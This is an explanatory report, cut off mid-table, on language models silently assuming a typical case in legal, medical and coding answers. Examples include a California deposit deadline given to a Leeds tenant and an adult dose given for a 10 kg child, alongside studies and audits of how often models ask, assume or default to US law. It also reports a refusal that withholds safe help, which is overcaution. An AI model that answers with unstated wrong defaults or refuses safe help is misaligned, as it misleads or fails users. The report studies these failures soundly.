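# Legal, medical and coding errors from language models that silently adopt default assumptions

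## What is a silent default, and how does it cause an error?

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People who ask them legal, medical or programming questions often leave out a fact that the right answer depends on. The model usually answers anyway, as if the user's case were typical. A *silent default* is an assumption about the user's case that shapes the answer but is not stated in it.

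A tenant in Leeds who has just moved out asks a language model, "How long does my landlord have to return my deposit?" The model answers 21 days, which is the deadline in California. Landlords there have 21 days after the move to return the money or itemise the deductions, according to California Courts' *Guide to security deposits in California*. In England and Wales, landlords must return the deposit within 10 days of both sides agreeing on the amount, according to the UK government's guide *Tenancy deposit protection*. If they cannot agree, a government-approved scheme protects the money and offers to settle the dispute for free. The model's answer therefore gives the tenant the wrong number of days and the wrong starting point, and it doesn't mention the scheme.

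A parent asks how much paracetamol (acetaminophen) to give a child who weighs 10 kg. The common-case answer is the adult dose of up to 1 g. Children need a *weight-based dose*, calculated from body weight, usually in milligrams per kilogram and with a maximum. bpacnz, a New Zealand publisher of prescribing guidance, gives 15 mg/kg by mouth every four to six hours, with at most 1 g per dose and 60 mg/kg a day. This child should therefore get 150 mg per dose, and a 1 g adult dose would be almost seven times as much.

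A programmer asks a coding model to make a shop's website show the price before the customer commits to an order. The model calls an existing function, `calculate_total`, and displays the result. But the function also saves the order, so every preview creates an order that nobody placed. This is a *side effect*, a change that a function makes beyond returning a value, such as to a record, a file or an account balance. Correct code would calculate the price without saving anything. Human programmers make the same mistake. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* points out that they rarely read the code they call, and rely on thin documentation and many unwritten assumptions.

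### How the answer comes about

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are set by training first on a very large body of text and then on examples and ratings of good answers. Many current models use the same procedure to write out some reasoning before they answer.

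Nothing in this procedure requires a check that the request contains the facts the answer needs. If the tenant names no country, some number of days still comes out as a likely continuation. (Which number wins depends on the training data and on what training rewards.)

A request is *underspecified* when it leaves out a decisive fact, so that several different answers would satisfy it. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same definition for the standing instructions that developers write for models. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical version, which treats a problem as a set of variables with constraints between them. Some variables have known values, and one variable, Y, is the answer. The request is underspecified if two or more values of Y fit the constraints and the known values. Its degree,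 k, is the smallest number of additional variables that one would need to know to determine Y, whatever their values turn out to be.

Fewer than k facts may be enough for a particular user. If a tenant replies "California", that is enough to determine the deadline. A tenant who replies "the UK" also has to say which part, because Scotland and Northern Ireland have separate deposit schemes.

### Missing facts and overridden facts

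In a *missing-fact error*, the user leaves out a decisive fact and the model assumes a wrong one without saying so. The tenant's 21 days is an example. In an *overridden-fact error*, the model is given the decisive fact but answers for a more common case. The parent stated the child's weight, so an answer of 1 g is an overridden-fact error. If the parent had written only "my daughter has a fever", the same answer would be a missing-fact error. The programmer's case could be either, depending on whether the model received the body of the function or only its name. Both labels were coined for this report.

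The split matters for remedies. A clarifying question can supply a missing fact. It does nothing for a fact the user has already given.

In law, the decisive fact is often the *jurisdiction*, the country, state or other territory whose law applies. A contract may include a *choice-of-law clause*, which names the law that governs the contract (as distinct from the court that hears disputes). If a model is given the contract but answers under a different law, that is also an overridden-fact error.

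### What a model can do about a missing fact

When a question omits a fact that the answer depends on, such as where the user lives, a language model can ask for it. It can also answer for several cases, such as California and England, or choose one case and state the assumption, as in "if you rent in California, 21 days". Or it can choose one case without saying so.

Researchers classify these responses in slightly different ways. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, add a category for generic explanations, such as "most countries set a deadline". Such an answer adopts no default, but it doesn't tell the tenant the deadline. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models hold back on questions they cannot properly answer, gives credit for asking for clarification or presenting several perspectives, but not for a single answer without any disclaimer.

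Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, counted how often models take each route. They tested three research agents (systems that search the web over many steps and then write a report). They took questions from existing benchmarks and removed the scope (time, place, population), replaced technical terms with generic words, and deleted stated preferences. They identified these kinds of detail from the chat logs of three junior researchers, who had to add such details before they got a satisfactory answer. With all three kinds removed, the agents handled questions from the ResearchQA benchmark as follows.

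| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi-DR | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

The pattern differs on another benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, where DR Tulu stated an assumption in 51.0% of runs and showed no awareness in 48.0%.

In three of the four conditions, runs in which the agent stated an assumption lost more quality than runs in which it did not notice the missing information. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is a serious one, which would make the comparison unfair to stated assumptions. The score also measures only how well a report meets the original need. It does not measure the main benefit of disclosure, which is that readers can tell when an answer does not apply to them. For example, a reader in Leeds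 who sees "California" knows to ignore the number.

Models can also have difficulty knowing how much to ask. Huang and colleagues found that, on logic problems with two missing facts, models underestimated the number of missing facts about four times as often as they overestimated it. A model that asks only one question may still be answering based on a default assumption.

A model that silently fills a gap in a request may have been able to detect that gap. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models, none newer than GPT-4.1, on 1,000 questions. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models caught a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60–80%. When asked simply to answer, they typically did so more than 95% of the time, and even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so on only about 5% of ambiguous questions. The detection rates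 somewhat overstate the models' ability to recognize ambiguity, since many of the same models also called clear questions ambiguous.

Asking a model the same question several times often fails to expose a hidden assumption, because every answer makes the same one. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) use the term *semantic collapse* for cases where repeated samples from a model all behave the same way although the request allows several readings. They drew ten programs for each underspecified task in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises. All ten behaved identically on 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and the version of the benchmark. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) uses their term "detrimental" collapse for the harmful case, in which the reading that every sample shares is wrong.

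### When a default is harmless

Almost every request leaves something unspecified, and nobody wants a model that asks about every gap. The correct answer to the parent, 150 mg, also assumes by default that the child will swallow the medicine. For paracetamol given into a vein, the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service sets the maximum single dose for a 10 kg patient at 75 mg, half as much. The assumption is safe for a parent at home, who has no drip, and it avoids a pointless question. If a nurse on a ward asked, the same assumption could lead to a double dose.

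How often a default is right depends on a *base rate*, which is how often a case occurs in a given population, such as a model's training data or its users. Suppose nine in ten people who ask a chatbot about deposits rent in California. An unexplained answer of "21 days" is then right for nine of them, and the tenth gets the same answer with no sign that it is wrong. A case that is common in the training data may also be rare among the model's users.

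Defaults are often right. Huang and colleagues mention a medical benchmark, MediQ, on which a mid-sized model reaches the correct answer in roughly 60–70% of cases from incomplete opening information. Yang and colleagues wrote 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, left some of them out of the instructions, and checked whether three models met them anyway. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. This figure was 70.7% for format requirements but only 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in some situations (a trip planner should mention visas, but only for foreign travel). The defaults were weakest where the right output depends on the user's circumstances. When developers updated a model, large drops in compliance were also almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. The models date from 2024 and early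 2025, so the percentages are dated.

A default causes an error only if the assumption is false for this user and the true fact would change the answer. Wen and colleagues removed "moderate-to-severe" from a question about how methotrexate works in eczema, and the resulting report still earned full marks because the omitted detail hardly affected the explanation. When they removed the mention of tonsil surgery from a question about a drug that controls bleeding, the report shifted towards bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

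### True somewhere, wrong here

A silent default can cause an error even when the model states a real rule. This differs from fabrication, the familiar legal failure of chatbots, as in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case in which lawyers filed court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. A California court website publishes the 21-day rule, so anyone who checks the claim will find it confirmed, but the rule does not apply in Leeds. As a real example, Wang and Suresh cite a report from the 2026 tax season of accountants in Canada correcting AI guidance that had applied US tax rules to Canadian taxpayers.

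In Wen and colleagues' tests, removing details from the questions made the reports less relevant without measurably making their citations less accurate. They could check citations for two agents on two benchmarks. When the questions lost all three kinds of detail, scores for meeting the user's need fell by 26% to 45%. The share of cited documents that supported the claims attached to them went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4 with tools, and neither change was statistically significant. DR Tulu's citations were poor with or without the details.

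A check for fabrication will therefore miss many silent defaults. In *Position*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) propose scoring legal answers by a stricter standard, warrant. Warrant is a relation W(c, a, k) between a claim c, an authority a (such as a statute) and a legal context k. It holds when the authority exists, supports the claim, applies in that context, is current on the relevant date, and has the legal force that the answer attributes to it. An answer that applies law from the wrong jurisdiction fails this standard. They note that ordinary scores miss this failure because "the proposition may be true somewhere else."

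One of Taranukhin and Shwartz's six test prompts closely resembles the tenant's question. A user writes that the landlord will not fix the heat and asks how many days there are to file a claim, without naming a place. They wrote three answers by hand and labelled each.

| Answer | Source exists | On topic | Sentence supported | Warrant | Response policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Generally" 30 days | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
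| Declines to give legal advice | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Says the deadline depends on place and other facts, offers the general steps, asks for location and notice date | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

The "source exists" label catches only invented sources, so the 30-day answer passes because it cites no sources. "Sentence supported" concerns whether authority backs the statement itself, and "warrant" applies the full test above. "Response policy" concerns the system's choice to answer, narrow the answer, ask, warn, abstain, or correct a false premise. The refusal has warrant because it claims almost nothing, but it fails on policy because it withholds help that would have been safe to give. In the full scheme, an answer that presents an unsupported deadline as settled law gets zero for policy on any high-risk question.

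Taranukhin and Shwartz also grade the support for each claim more finely, as direct, inferential, partial, contradicted, not addressed, out of scope or unsettled. "Out of scope" means that the source is real but does not apply because of its place, date, court or legal status. The 21-day figure given to the tenant in Leeds would get that label.

The heating example is slightly unclear because nobody ties its 30 days to a statute, and the number may be invented. In a clearer example from the same exercise, a user has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. An answer of "yes" can cite a real rule, Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A), but the next paragraph of that rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The answer passes on existence and topic, gets "partial" for support, and fails on warrant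 and policy. If the other party were a private company, the same answer would pass on all five. All 18 answers in the exercise were written by hand and no deployed model was involved, so the exercise shows that the labels can be used to distinguish such answers, but not how often models produce them.

A *paired test* uses two requests that differ in one decisive fact to check that the answer changes with that fact. In this pair the user named the department, so "30 days" is an overridden-fact error that a clarifying question would not have prevented.

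## Why do models answer for the common case?

The usual explanation for silent defaults is frequency. If a model's training data contains more text about California's 21-day rule than about England's rule, the model is more likely to answer "21 days". A short calculation shows how this could produce the same answer every time. Experiments partly support this explanation, but they also find defaults that frequency does not predict.

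### How a 70% case becomes the only answer

For an underspecified request, the probability that a model gives a certain answer is a sum over the cases that the request fits:

P(answer | request) = Σ P(case | request) × P(answer | request, case)

The bar means "given". *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar breakdown, with a term for how common each set of background conditions is. It uses *default world* to mean the conditions that hold in most written examples of a task.

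Suppose a tenant asks how soon a landlord must return a deposit but doesn't name a place, and the wording makes California 70% likely, England 20%, and somewhere with a 30-day deadline 10%. (These numbers are invented.) If the model always gives the right rule for each place, it gives the Californian answer, "21 days", with probability 70%, the English one with 20% and "30 days" with 10%. Patchy knowledge of the rarer cases makes the imbalance worse. If the model says "21 days" in 40% of the English cases, the probability of "21 days" rises to 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 78%.

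The user sees only one reply, so the system has to pick. If it always picks the likeliest answer, every tenant gets "21 days", and a 70% share has become 100%. Many systems pick partly at random instead. A setting called *temperature*, T, controls how random the choice is: the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With the original shares of 70, 20 and 10%, and each answer treated as a single token, this gives:

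| Temperature | Californian answer | English answer | "30 days" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 99% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If a model can give only one answer, it will also be right most often by always answering for California, which is correct for 70% of these tenants. A model that picked a jurisdiction at random, in proportion to each one's share of tenants, would be right for only 0.70² + 0.20² + 0.10² = 54%. So training or testing that counts correct answers, and gives no credit for asking a clarifying question or covering several cases, favours the silent default.

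Predicting words is enough to teach a model what is typical. In *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions*, Weir, Poliak and Van Durme (2020) tested BERT and RoBERTa, two early models that fill in missing words, without training them for the task. They described 266 everyday things using properties that people had listed in a psychological study. For "A ___ has fur", the larger RoBERTa model ranked dog, cat and fox highest. When the description also mentioned size, claws, teeth, a brown colour and a home in the woods, "bear" came first. In terms of the formula, each added property changed P(case | request), and the model ranked the most typical animal first when the description was bare.

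### How a common case can outweigh a stated fact

The sum above covers a missing fact, but odds are easier to use for an overridden one. Suppose questions about doses concern adults 50 times as often as children, so the prior odds are 50 to 1 for an adult. If a request contains a cue, such as a phrase, that is 20 times as common in questions about children, the odds fall to 2.5 to 1 for an adult, or about 71%. A model that picks the most likely case will still give the adult dose every time, even though the cue is strong evidence for a child. A second, independent cue that is 5 times as common in questions about children would make the odds 2 to 1 for a child.

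This calculation illustrates the idea. It is not a measured account of what happens inside a model, and the numbers are made up.

The parent in the earlier example gave a weight of 10 kg. No adult weighs that little, so the model should conclude that the patient is a child, whatever the prior odds. If it still answers for an adult, it must be treating the stated weight as weaker evidence than it is.

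McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, explain why this could happen. By Bayes' rule, finding the likeliest output for an input means maximising P(input | output) × P(output), where P(output) is how common the output is in general. If only one output fits the input, P(input | output) is zero for all the others, so P(output) should not matter. But a trained network is unlikely to estimate P(input | output) perfectly. If it gives some wrong outputs a value above zero, the more common ones have an advantage. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model should behave as if it computed these two quantities, not that it actually does.

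### Do models do worse when the right answer is unusual?

McCoy and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with eleven tasks, most of which a simple procedure can solve. One task was to decode a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the hidden text was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words, although the same rule decodes both. When GPT-4 had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was not.

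GPT-4 also made mistakes on rare versions of common tasks. It gave the correct answer, 622.4, when asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. Decoding a cipher that shifts letters by 12 places is no harder than decoding one that shifts them by 13, but the 13-place version is over 100 times as common in Internet text. GPT-4 decoded one 12-place message as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" instead of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning."

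Wu and colleagues chose 11 tasks that models did well on, changed one condition in each, and stated the change in the prompt. For example, models had to add numbers in base 9 instead of base 10, run Python programs in which list indices start at 1 instead of 0, or place chords on a guitar with retuned strings. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 usually did better than chance under the new conditions, but consistently and substantially worse than under the usual ones.

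To check whether the models had misunderstood the changed condition, Wu and colleagues added a much easier question that depends on it, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 usually answered these questions correctly but still did worse on the main task. This matters when a prompt overrides a default assumption, because a model may be able to answer a question about the stated fact and still fail to apply it.

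Difficulty alone doesn't explain the models' results on the altered tasks. They did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to ordinary arithmetic and base 16 has six extra digits to base 11's one. Bases 8 and 16 are more common in text, especially in computing. Similarly, GPT-4's best result among the altered guitar tunings came with drop-D, a popular tuning. Including up to 16 worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gap in arithmetic but did not close it for bases 9, 11 and 16.

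Both studies mostly count answers as right or wrong, so lower accuracy under unusual conditions doesn't prove that the model answered for the usual ones. A wrong sum in base 9, for example, is not necessarily the sum in base 10. Wu and colleagues' drawing task gives more direct evidence. They asked GPT-4 to write code for pictures of objects turned upside down or sideways, and it often left the object, such as a house or a penguin, the usual way up. In their logic task, models judged more accurately whether a conclusion followed from its premises when the correct answer matched their own ratings of whether the conclusion was true in the real world. This suggests that they sometimes ignored the premises and judged the conclusion on its own.

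*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes similar failures but does not replicate the earlier work. Researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify the logical or mathematical rule at the core of each standard problem and rewrite the problem with an altered premise. In the failures described, fine-tuned models applied the rule they had memorised despite the new premise. These are overridden-fact errors in the full sense, but the examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

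The effect is smaller in reasoning models. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the earlier tests on a preview version of OpenAI's o1, which writes out hidden reasoning before it answers. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. But it scored about equally well on the common and rare versions of the original tasks. A gap reappeared on harder tasks, such as sorting words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. When o1 had to form acronyms from the second letter of each word, it was right 99.9% of the time but used far more tokens than it did with first letters. Newer models may well do better on these tests.

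These results are evidence that models tend to be more accurate when the answer or task is common. None of them came from changing the training data, and the tasks were ciphers and sums. Tests in medicine and law are needed to show whether models are also less accurate when the patient or the governing law is unusual.

### Defaults that frequency does not predict

Models also settle on defaults where no answer is obviously more common than another. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) wrote puzzles with several correct solutions. Each of five items (E1 to E5) had to get a different value (V1 to V5), and a list of excluded pairs left exactly two, four or six valid assignments. The prompt said that any valid solution was acceptable. They ran each of these 72 puzzles 32 times on four open-weight models, and did the same with 48 logic puzzles in ordinary English, adapted from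 the ZebraLogic benchmark by removing clues.

Each model strongly favoured one solution per puzzle. The table shows the favoured solution's share of valid answers, averaged across the four models, next to the share the most frequent solution would reach by chance if a model were equally likely to choose any solution.

| Puzzles | Share of the favourite solution | Share under even choice |
|---|---|---|
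| Symbolic, two solutions | 78–88% | 57% |
| Symbolic, six solutions | 58–72% | 26% |
| ZebraLogic, four solutions | 65–78% | 35% |

(Even choice gives 57% rather than 50% with two solutions because 32 random draws rarely split exactly in half.)

Any two of the three main models favoured the same answer on 63–81% of the symbolic puzzles, compared with about 30% if one of them had chosen at random. Asking a second model is therefore a weak check on a default, as is asking the same model again in cases of semantic collapse in code.

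The models could still produce the other solutions. When Hou and Tang added facts that ruled out all but one solution, the models gave that one 95–100% of the time on average in the symbolic puzzles and 77–100% in ZebraLogic. This suggests that when a model gets an answer wrong because a fact is missing, it will often switch to the right answer once the user supplies that fact.

Hou and Tang then asked why models favour one solution. They proposed that models behave as if they searched in a fixed order, starting with the item that has the fewest remaining options, trying its values in the order the prompt lists them, and reporting the first complete solution. They compared this rule with going through the items by name, from E1 to E5. They wrote 48 new puzzles and recorded each rule's predictions before running the models. Where the two rules disagreed, 42–48% of the outputs from the three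 main models matched the fewest-options rule and 11–16% matched name order. A large share matched neither. The item with the fewest options is also the one the puzzle mentions most often, so the tests can't show which property matters.

The strongest evidence comes from changing the order. When arbitrary words replaced V1 to V5, reversing the order in which the prompt listed them made the solution favoured by the new order 42 to 49 percentage points more common. Shuffling the presentation also made answers much more varied, while telling the model to choose at random had almost no effect on variety. On the six-solution puzzles, shuffling took Qwen3-1.7B from using the equivalent of about 2.5 solutions to 4.6. Because Hou and Tang changed the order experimentally, their results establish it as a cause, at least for small puzzles. They did not test open-ended questions. If the effect carries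 over, the default in a legal or medical answer could depend partly on the order in which a request lists its facts.

An older result counts against the simple explanation that models default to whatever is most common in their training text. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, studied an LSTM, a type of network common before today's designs, trained on Wikipedia. They separated the contribution of particular words to each prediction from that of constants the network adds regardless of the sentence. When they kept only the contribution of some of these constants, the model chose the right verb form for at least 97% of sentences with a singular subject and at most 33% of sentences with a plural one. The model defaulted to the singular and needed evidence from the sentence to choose the plural, even though the plural forms of the test verbs were over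 five times as common in the training text as the singular forms.

For pronouns, the default did match the majority. The model preferred "he" unless something pointed to a woman, and "he" was nearly four times as common as "she" in the training text. In sentences about two unmistakably female people, such as a bride, the model preferred "he" 1.2% of the time. When both people had stereotypically female jobs, such as nurse, it preferred "he" 84.6% of the time. As in the odds example, a weak cue lost to the default and a strong one overrode it. Jumelet and colleagues concluded that a default class does not directly follow training frequency and probably depends on the linguistic phenomenon. They got similar results from a second LSTM, but both models are tiny and old by current standards, and choosing "is" or "are" is very different from choosing which country's law applies.

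### How training on preferences can discourage questions

How common a case is could explain why a model assumes it, but not why the model answers instead of asking. Su and Cardie found that models often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but still answer it. This suggests that an inability to recognise ambiguity is not the main obstacle.

Most chat models go through *preference training*. Raters compare two or more replies to the same message, and training makes replies like the preferred one more likely. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that this favours answers that presume what the user meant, because raters usually judge replies without seeing how the conversation would have continued.

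Suppose ten raters judge replies to the tenant's question, and seven have California in mind, two England and one somewhere else. "You have 21 days" looks complete and correct to the seven. "Where do you live?" doesn't give any of the ten a deadline yet. If each rater could answer that question and then judge the deadline that followed, all ten might be satisfied.

Zhang and colleagues built a training method on this idea. They took search questions for which earlier annotators had recorded several acceptable answers, and assigned each answer to a separate hypothetical user who wanted it. A direct reply's score is the share of these users whose expected answer it matches. If the model asks a clarifying question instead, a simulator writes each user's response, the model answers each one, and the score is the share of users who get the answer they expected. In the example, the direct reply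 would score 0.7 and the question up to 1.0. Ties go to the direct reply, so the method does not reward asking a question when every user wants the same answer.

On three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this labelling improved F1, a measure of how well a model's answers match those users expected, by about 4–5% over standard preference labels. It also made the models 3% more accurate at deciding when to ask. The gain shows that how raters judge replies can change how well a model clarifies. It does not show that single-reply judgements are why deployed models rarely ask, which Zhang and colleagues present as speculation. Their users were simulated, and the questions had answers a few words long.

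Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) had already tested preference training more directly in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. *Grounding* is the work people do in conversation to make sure they understand each other. The researchers counted three kinds of grounding: clarifying questions, follow-up questions, and acknowledgements such as "I see". They took human conversations in emotional support, language teaching and persuasion, gave a model each conversation up to a certain point, and asked it to write the expert's next message. GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the humans' to contain any of these acts. In the support and persuasion conversations, it never asked a clarifying question.

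To find the cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, in two stages and tested it ten times during each. Training on example conversations had no measurable effect on how well the model's grounding matched that of the human experts. Preference training made the match progressively worse for all three grounding acts (correlations with training steps ranged from −0.70 to −0.89). One likely reason is that the preferred replies in the preference data contained questions less often than the rejected ones (13.77% against 18.35%).

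That preference data was synthetic, so the experiment alone is weak evidence about human raters. But Shaikh and colleagues found changes in the same direction in a separate family of models trained on real human feedback. With one common training method, the rate of grounding acts fell by 12.1% on average and agreement with humans fell by 42.5%. With another, they fell by 7.0% and 39.0%.

These results show that preference training is a cause of poorer grounding in small models, but they are weaker evidence about clarifying questions. Even the human supporters asked one in only about 3% of their messages. The Mistral model asked them in 0.47% of messages before preference training and 0.93% after, too few to say whether the rate changed. After training, its questions were less well matched to the moments when people ask. When told to ask more, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 42% of its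 messages, compared with 28% for the human supporters, but the timing still agreed poorly with theirs. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that the problem extends to legal and medical advice, but they did not test this.

A model can also have a default answer without preference training. Hou and Tang tested Olmo 3 7B Think at successive stages of its training. Before any preference training, its most common solution already made up 64% of the valid answers. That share was 6 percentage points higher after preference training, but the system prompt had also changed, which may explain the rise.

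### What is known about the training text

If frequency matters, the next step is to examine the training data, which is possible for some older models. Weir and colleagues note that BERT learned from books and English Wikipedia, and Jumelet and colleagues could count verbs and pronouns in their model's training text. Wu and colleagues had no information about the training data of the four models they tested, so they inferred which conditions were rare. They point out that if some of those conditions were in fact well covered, the true effect of unfamiliar conditions could be larger than the one they measured.

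The language mix of a training set would not reveal which jurisdiction's law a model assumes by default, because English text can describe deposit rules in Leeds, Lagos or Los Angeles. Predicting the tenant's answer from frequency would require knowing how many passages about deposits concern each jurisdiction, and predicting the parent's would require knowing how many passages about doses concern children. The audit in the next section instead examines which country's law appears in answers to legal questions in English and Chinese.

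The link between the make-up of the training text and the answer "21 days" is plausible but remains an inference. A direct test would train the same model twice, with different amounts of Californian law in the text, and compare the answers. McCoy, Wu and Jumelet and their colleagues studied finished models, Hou and Tang mainly changed the prompts, and Shaikh and colleagues varied only the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text.

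## Which country's law do models apply when the user names none?

When a question in English names no country, current models often compare several countries or answer in general terms. When they pick one country, it is usually the United States. For questions in Chinese, they apply Chinese law about half the time. The most direct evidence comes from Wang and Suresh, who audited seven models in 2026.

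### An audit in English and Chinese

Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Tax filing and payment procedures" and "Minimum wage setting mechanisms". They removed the names of countries, statutes and agencies, and a bilingual researcher wrote each prompt in English and Chinese. They tested four models from US developers (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B).

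A *system prompt* is a standing instruction that an operator, such as a company running a chatbot, places before the user's message. Wang and Suresh ran every prompt under three conditions:

- no system prompt
- "You are a helpful assistant. Answer the question directly and concisely."
- an instruction to answer directly and "Give only one answer: state your single best response."

This produced 60 × 7 × 2 × 3 = 2,520 responses. One bilingual annotator labelled them all by hand, without knowing which model had written each one. The annotator labelled a response "US" if it named the United States as its single framework or relied on US institutions such as the IRS, the federal tax agency. The labels for China and other single jurisdictions worked the same way. Responses labelled "several" named two or more jurisdictions without choosing one, and those labelled "generic" were not specific to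 any place.

Wang and Suresh report the US and Chinese models separately. Combining the two groups gives these shares of responses:

| System prompt | Language | US | China | Another place | Several | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 46.2% | 25.5% |
| Direct and concise | English | 25.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 28.1% | 45.2% |
| One answer only | English | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
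| None | Chinese | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Direct and concise | Chinese | 1.4% | 45.2% | 0.2% | 9.5% | 43.6% |
| One answer only | Chinese | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 42.9% |

The language of the prompt affected which country's framework the models used far more than where the developer was based. Across the three conditions, the US models used a Chinese framework for 49% of Chinese prompts, and the Chinese models did so for 51%. For English prompts, the US models used a US framework 43% of the time and the Chinese models 39%. In every model and under every system prompt, English made a US framework more likely and Chinese made a Chinese one more likely.

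The models differed in how often they committed to one country. GPT-5.4 used a US framework for 25% of English prompts, and Gemini 3 Flash for 54%.

### How much do the operator's instructions matter?

For English prompts, the instruction to give one answer roughly tripled the share of US answers, from 23.6% to 74.5%, although it doesn't mention the United States. This fits the previous section's calculation, in which a model limited to one answer picks the most likely place.

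An ordinary instruction to be direct and concise had almost no effect on the share of answers that applied US law. It mainly replaced comparisons of several countries with generic explanations. So an operator who asks for short answers does not necessarily cause the model to default to US law, but one who rules out "it depends where you live" probably does.

For Chinese prompts, the operator's instructions had little effect on how often the models used a Chinese framework. The models used one for 51.0% of prompts with no system prompt and 53.3% when instructed to give one answer. Even with that instruction, many of the other answers were generic.

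The US models also chose a third jurisdiction for 21% of English prompts when told to give one answer. Some of these choices may have been sensible, because one of the topics was value-added tax, which the United States does not have.

### Is language a good cue to jurisdiction?

A user's language is some evidence of where they live, but how reliable it is depends on who uses the service. A default to Chinese law may suit most people who write to a general chatbot in Chinese. If a Canadian university offers the same model to its students, nearly all who write in Chinese live in Canada, so that default is nearly always wrong. Wang and Suresh point out that immigrants and international students often ask about their new country's rules in the language they find most comfortable. These users are also less likely to know the rules well enough to spot the mistake.

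English is a weaker cue, because many countries with different laws use it.

The audit doesn't isolate the effect of language. The Chinese prompts use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. The prompt about administrative appeals also uses *xingzheng fuyi*, the name of a mainland Chinese procedure. Wang and Suresh acknowledge that the translated wording may matter and that companies may add hidden instructions to models reached over the Internet. They suggest the mix of training text and preference training as possible causes but didn't test either.

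### How far the audit's figures go

The 74.5% figure is an upper limit on silent defaults, because a response that opens with "In the United States" gets the same label as one that gives a US rule without saying so. The labels also have no category for clarifying questions, so the results don't show how often the models asked where the user lived.

The prompts are short noun phrases that read like titles of encyclopaedia articles. "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" calls for a general explanation more than "How long do I have to claim?" does. But real questions often contain clues to the place, such as a currency or the word "council". The rate for real questions could therefore be higher or lower. Wang and Suresh describe the prompts as diagnostic probes rather than a sample of what people ask.

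The labels seem fairly reliable. A second person labelled 150 of the responses and agreed with the first on 125. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.78.

Wang and Suresh used a temperature of 0.1, so each model nearly always gave its most likely answer. They tested only two languages. No users took part, so the audit measures which country the models assumed but not how many people that assumption misled.

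### Real questions, with and without web search

*WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,077 English requests for information that people sent to chatbots, selected from four collections of conversations dated 2023 to 2025. Most are on sensitive subjects such as money, health, religion and law, but only 247 are legal questions.

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the questions with and without web search. GPT-5.4-mini judged the replies for several faults, including "US bias". It first had to check the question for any sign of a country, such as a place name or a mention of the NHS. If there was none, it looked for US defaults in the reply, such as a US agency presented as the authority or a dollar limit presented as universal. A reply failed if it contained such a default without a clear warning that the information was American or that local rules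 might differ.

This test is closer to the definition of a silent default than Wang and Suresh's labels are, because a reply that states its assumption passes. These are the failure rates, divided into factual questions, which have a checkable answer, and analytical ones, which call for advice or judgement:

| Model | Factual, no search | Factual, search | Analytical, no search | Analytical, search |
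|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.9% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
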